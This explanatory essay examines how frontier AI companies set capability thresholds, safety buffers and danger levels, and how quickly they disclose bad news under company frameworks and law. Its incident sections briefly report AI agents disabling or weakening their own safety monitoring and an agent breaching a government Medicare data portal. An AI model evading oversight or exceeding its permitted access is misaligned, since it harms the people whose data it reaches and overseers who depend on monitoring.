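*Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines OpenAI's two levels of dangerous capability. High is the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical is the ability to open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model at Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

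For each test, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold", often the score that 80% of human experts fail to beat, but no single score sets the level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results for the High level in biology.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
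| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a raw score can understate what a model knows. The last column gives an upper limit by counting refused questions as correct. On the test of hands-on knowledge, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and declined to answer another 16 in full, so the adjustment takes it over the threshold. Astra is above the threshold on two tests by its raw scores and on three by its adjusted scores. OpenAI used the adjusted count and concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High.

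The adjustment can also produce a misleading jump. Astra's safety training made it refuse more often than earlier models, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large rises in some reported scores to that training. Someone who plotted the adjusted scores over time might think the model had become much more dangerous, when the main change was that it refused more.

Readers can't easily build a long series from these documents. OpenAI warns that scores in earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its tests and grading change. The Astra card has a dated change log, and an entry for 22 September records a correction to Astra's health scores after a configuration error. Like METR's log, the entry doesn't give the old and new values.

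The threshold for Critical in biology is even less settled. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four tests, three of which were new. OpenAI set the thresholds for the new tests partly from a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls these thresholds preliminary and expects to change them, so a future model could reach Critical, or stay below it, because a threshold changed.

### Alert values and safety margins

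Models improve between tests, so a company needs a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" below each of its critical capability levels to flag any model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer.

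The buffer has to cover the progress expected between tests. If an ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons have recently done, and a company tests for it every six months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between tests. The alert therefore has to be set below a third of the dangerous level. If a test can also understate the ability by half a doubling, the factor rises to 4.5.

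Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a numerical margin of this kind, a required sixfold buffer in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods). It also required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, so a model that barely passed one round would be tested again before it could use up the buffer. Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer in October 2024. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. The replacement, an informal estimate of how further research would affect a model's abilities, is more realistic but gives outsiders less to check.

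Google's alerts have given readers an early signal at least once. Google wrote in its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and that later models might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future. The reported level stayed the same, much as a credit rating does when an agency puts it on a watchlist.

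However, Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it is also the simplest way to dismiss an inconvenient alert. Outsiders can tell which has happened only if Google publishes the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk's analysis, credits the new version with improvements but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

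### When a company cannot rule a danger out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in 2025, allowed a model to keep the company's ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had not established that the model could give novices significant help with chemical or biological weapons, but the company could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if later tests showed the model was below the threshold.

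OpenAI moved even faster with Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, the first to receive that designation. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

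OpenAI raised the level even though the evidence was mixed. Its experts had watched Astra break into a well-protected browser and operating system without human guidance, but Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests.

Under these rules, preliminary evidence is enough to raise a level, but lowering it takes new evidence that rules out the danger. This is a form of hysteresis, and it suits a danger whose harm would far outweigh the burden of the safeguards. For biology, OpenAI says that laboratory studies of how much a model helps people may eventually change Astra's High designation.

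It isn't smoothing, provided readers understand that the level is a rule for action. But "cannot rule out" could mean a 10% chance or an 80% chance. A company could solve this by publishing a probability beside the level, which would have let readers see how much the evidence on Astra changed between 7 August and 1 September.

Probabilities would also make the statements testable. If a company says it can't rule out a level whenever it sees a 30% chance, but nearly all of those statements are later confirmed, it is waiting too long to make them. Astra's was confirmed, but one case isn't enough to judge by. Opus 4's is still unresolved. A summary by hugobowne in *CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic considers the same threshold "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview, but that is a later and stronger model.

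### Moving the line instead of the level

There is no clear public case of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind lowering a danger level it had already given a model. Test scores sometimes fall from one model to the next. On one biology test run by the nonprofit SecureBio, Astra scored 61.6%, down from its predecessor's 67.6%, but OpenAI kept both models at High.

The companies have changed the thresholds more often than the levels. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. Reaching it now required only further tests and faster preparation, instead of the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for those safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and said it would handle the risk through other policies. This ended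 a series of persuasion ratings in which GPT-4o had been rated medium risk the year before.

In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires that a model can stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing before and after May. The judgment is also difficult to check from outside. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic's decision to place that model below the threshold rests mostly on tests run by people, not on automated scores.

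The threshold for automated AI research has been the least stable. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what its policy would have required if the model had reached the threshold. This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain judgment, because the precaution no longer depended on deciding whether the model had reached the threshold.

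Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later and revised this threshold again in April and July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts the threshold as met if models can replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. The July revision clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

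Measurements are now close to that line. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's October estimate, about double the earlier pace, is closer still. METR's baseline and tasks differ somewhat from those in the policy, and its range was wide, so a small revision or another edit to the definition could change whether the line has been crossed. Anthropic logs each edit and usually explains it. It could also say whether its current models would have crossed the line under the old wording, much as METR shows two versions of its chart.

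### How soon bad news comes out

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering events up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. A change just after that date could therefore take about seven months to appear in a report. If Anthropic decides that a new model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed in public, the policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days. This deadline does not apply when a safeguard fails.

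In its report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been missing from some contractors' conversations for eleven months. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk retroactively. This was not smoothing, because a company can't report a failure it doesn't know about. But a risk level may stay steady only because nobody has found the problem yet.

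The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that most press coverage led with the change from "very low" to "low", but considered the missing filters more serious. A one-word change in a summary is easier to report than a safeguard failure in the fourth section of a 186-page document. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thought moderately better of Anthropic because it had revealed alarming things it did not have to.

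OpenAI has disclosed incidents involving its AI agents in batches. By 16 October 2026 it had disclosed 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Any May or June incident first disclosed in October was at least three months old. Publishing in batches can also make a month with many disclosures look like a month with many incidents. A table showing when each incident happened, was discovered and was published would correct this.

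A company may need time to investigate or fix a weakness before it tells the public, but that doesn't justify keeping the news from the people affected. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the officials responsible for the portal could not check the damage themselves.

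OpenAI has also disclosed incidents without waiting for an explanation. On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. It offered a possible harmless reason but said it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before issuing the statement, and they withheld the methods and did not name the algorithms. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies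 also moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* cites a Financial Times report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. It is too early to know whether the fall will last, or how much of it came from the statement rather than from guesses about what the statement left out.

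The market reaction is a weak argument for smoothing. Releasing this news in small steps would have left most people with a false picture and given an advantage to those who knew more. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards, so attentive traders may have suspected something. The companies had good reason to hide the methods, since details could help attackers. They could still limit speculation by naming more of the widely used systems that are safe, if that would not reveal which ones are weak.

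Readers could also act on the statement, because a bank can move to the new standards sooner without knowing which algorithm is weak. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat, so readers had a second source, one with no product to sell.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they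 use internally.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk. A data breach with minor effects might not qualify. The reports are confidential, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries.

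The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must build a safety margin into their risk levels. They must update their report on a model when they have reason to believe its safety case has been materially undermined. For their most capable models, they must normally also update the report at least every six months. Deadlines for a first report on a serious incident range from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Both kinds of report go to regulators, and the public may see only a summary.

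OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices meet both sets of rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers, external reporting of incidents and a process for changing the framework.

Neither set of rules mentions smoothing, but both restrict reporting a false risk level more than reporting a change late. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. If a company believed a model had probably reached a dangerous level but published a lower one to avoid a jump, it would find that statement hard to defend. Saying nothing is much safer legally, because the law doesn't require a company to publish each internal test. The company can wait for the next model release or framework update. The EU rules also leave room for delay, since regulators may know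 about a change long before the public does.

### Burying bad news or crying wolf

If companies were free to smooth their risk statements, outsiders would struggle to tell caution from self-interest, as they do with credit ratings. A company that waits for a third test before raising a risk level may be filtering out noise or protecting a launch date, and outsiders would need the dates and results of the first two tests to know which. A company could also announce good news at once but average bad news over several months, while making each delay look reasonable.

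The consequences attached to a capability level also affect how honestly a company reports it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic turned some of its former commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other companies don't. This makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model has crossed a capability threshold, so its reports may become more candid, but such an admission now guarantees less protection.

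Reporting every reading has its own problems. A company tests many unfinished versions of a model, and some scores will be high by chance or because of a faulty test. Publishing them all would make the important changes hard to spot and might help thieves work out which model was worth stealing. The company should filter instead, publishing when its best estimate changes enough to matter, as OpenAI did on 7 August, and leaving the individual scores for the later system card.

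OpenAI's handling of its text-writing model GPT-2 is the usual example of an AI company raising a false alarm. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version because it feared misuse, such as the mass production of fake news. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton titled a blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

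The GPT-2 case does little to support smoothing revisions. OpenAI issued one warning and withdrew it as evidence came in, so critics were objecting to the original judgment rather than the reversal. Users lost little from the delayed release, so even a small chance of serious harm could have justified it. The main weakness was that OpenAI had published no threshold or test score for critics to examine. They had to take the warning on trust, and many thought it was publicity. Sceptics can find far more to examine and dispute in the Astra documents.

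Direct evidence on how people react to repeated AI warnings is scarce. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest, with three survey experiments involving 10,800 participants. Reading about catastrophic AI risks made people more concerned about those risks and no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the idea that one alarming message crowds out other concerns, but it doesn't show how people react after many warnings or how officials respond. A regulator could begin to find out by recording what officials do after each change in a company's risk level, and whether they do less as the changes accumulate.
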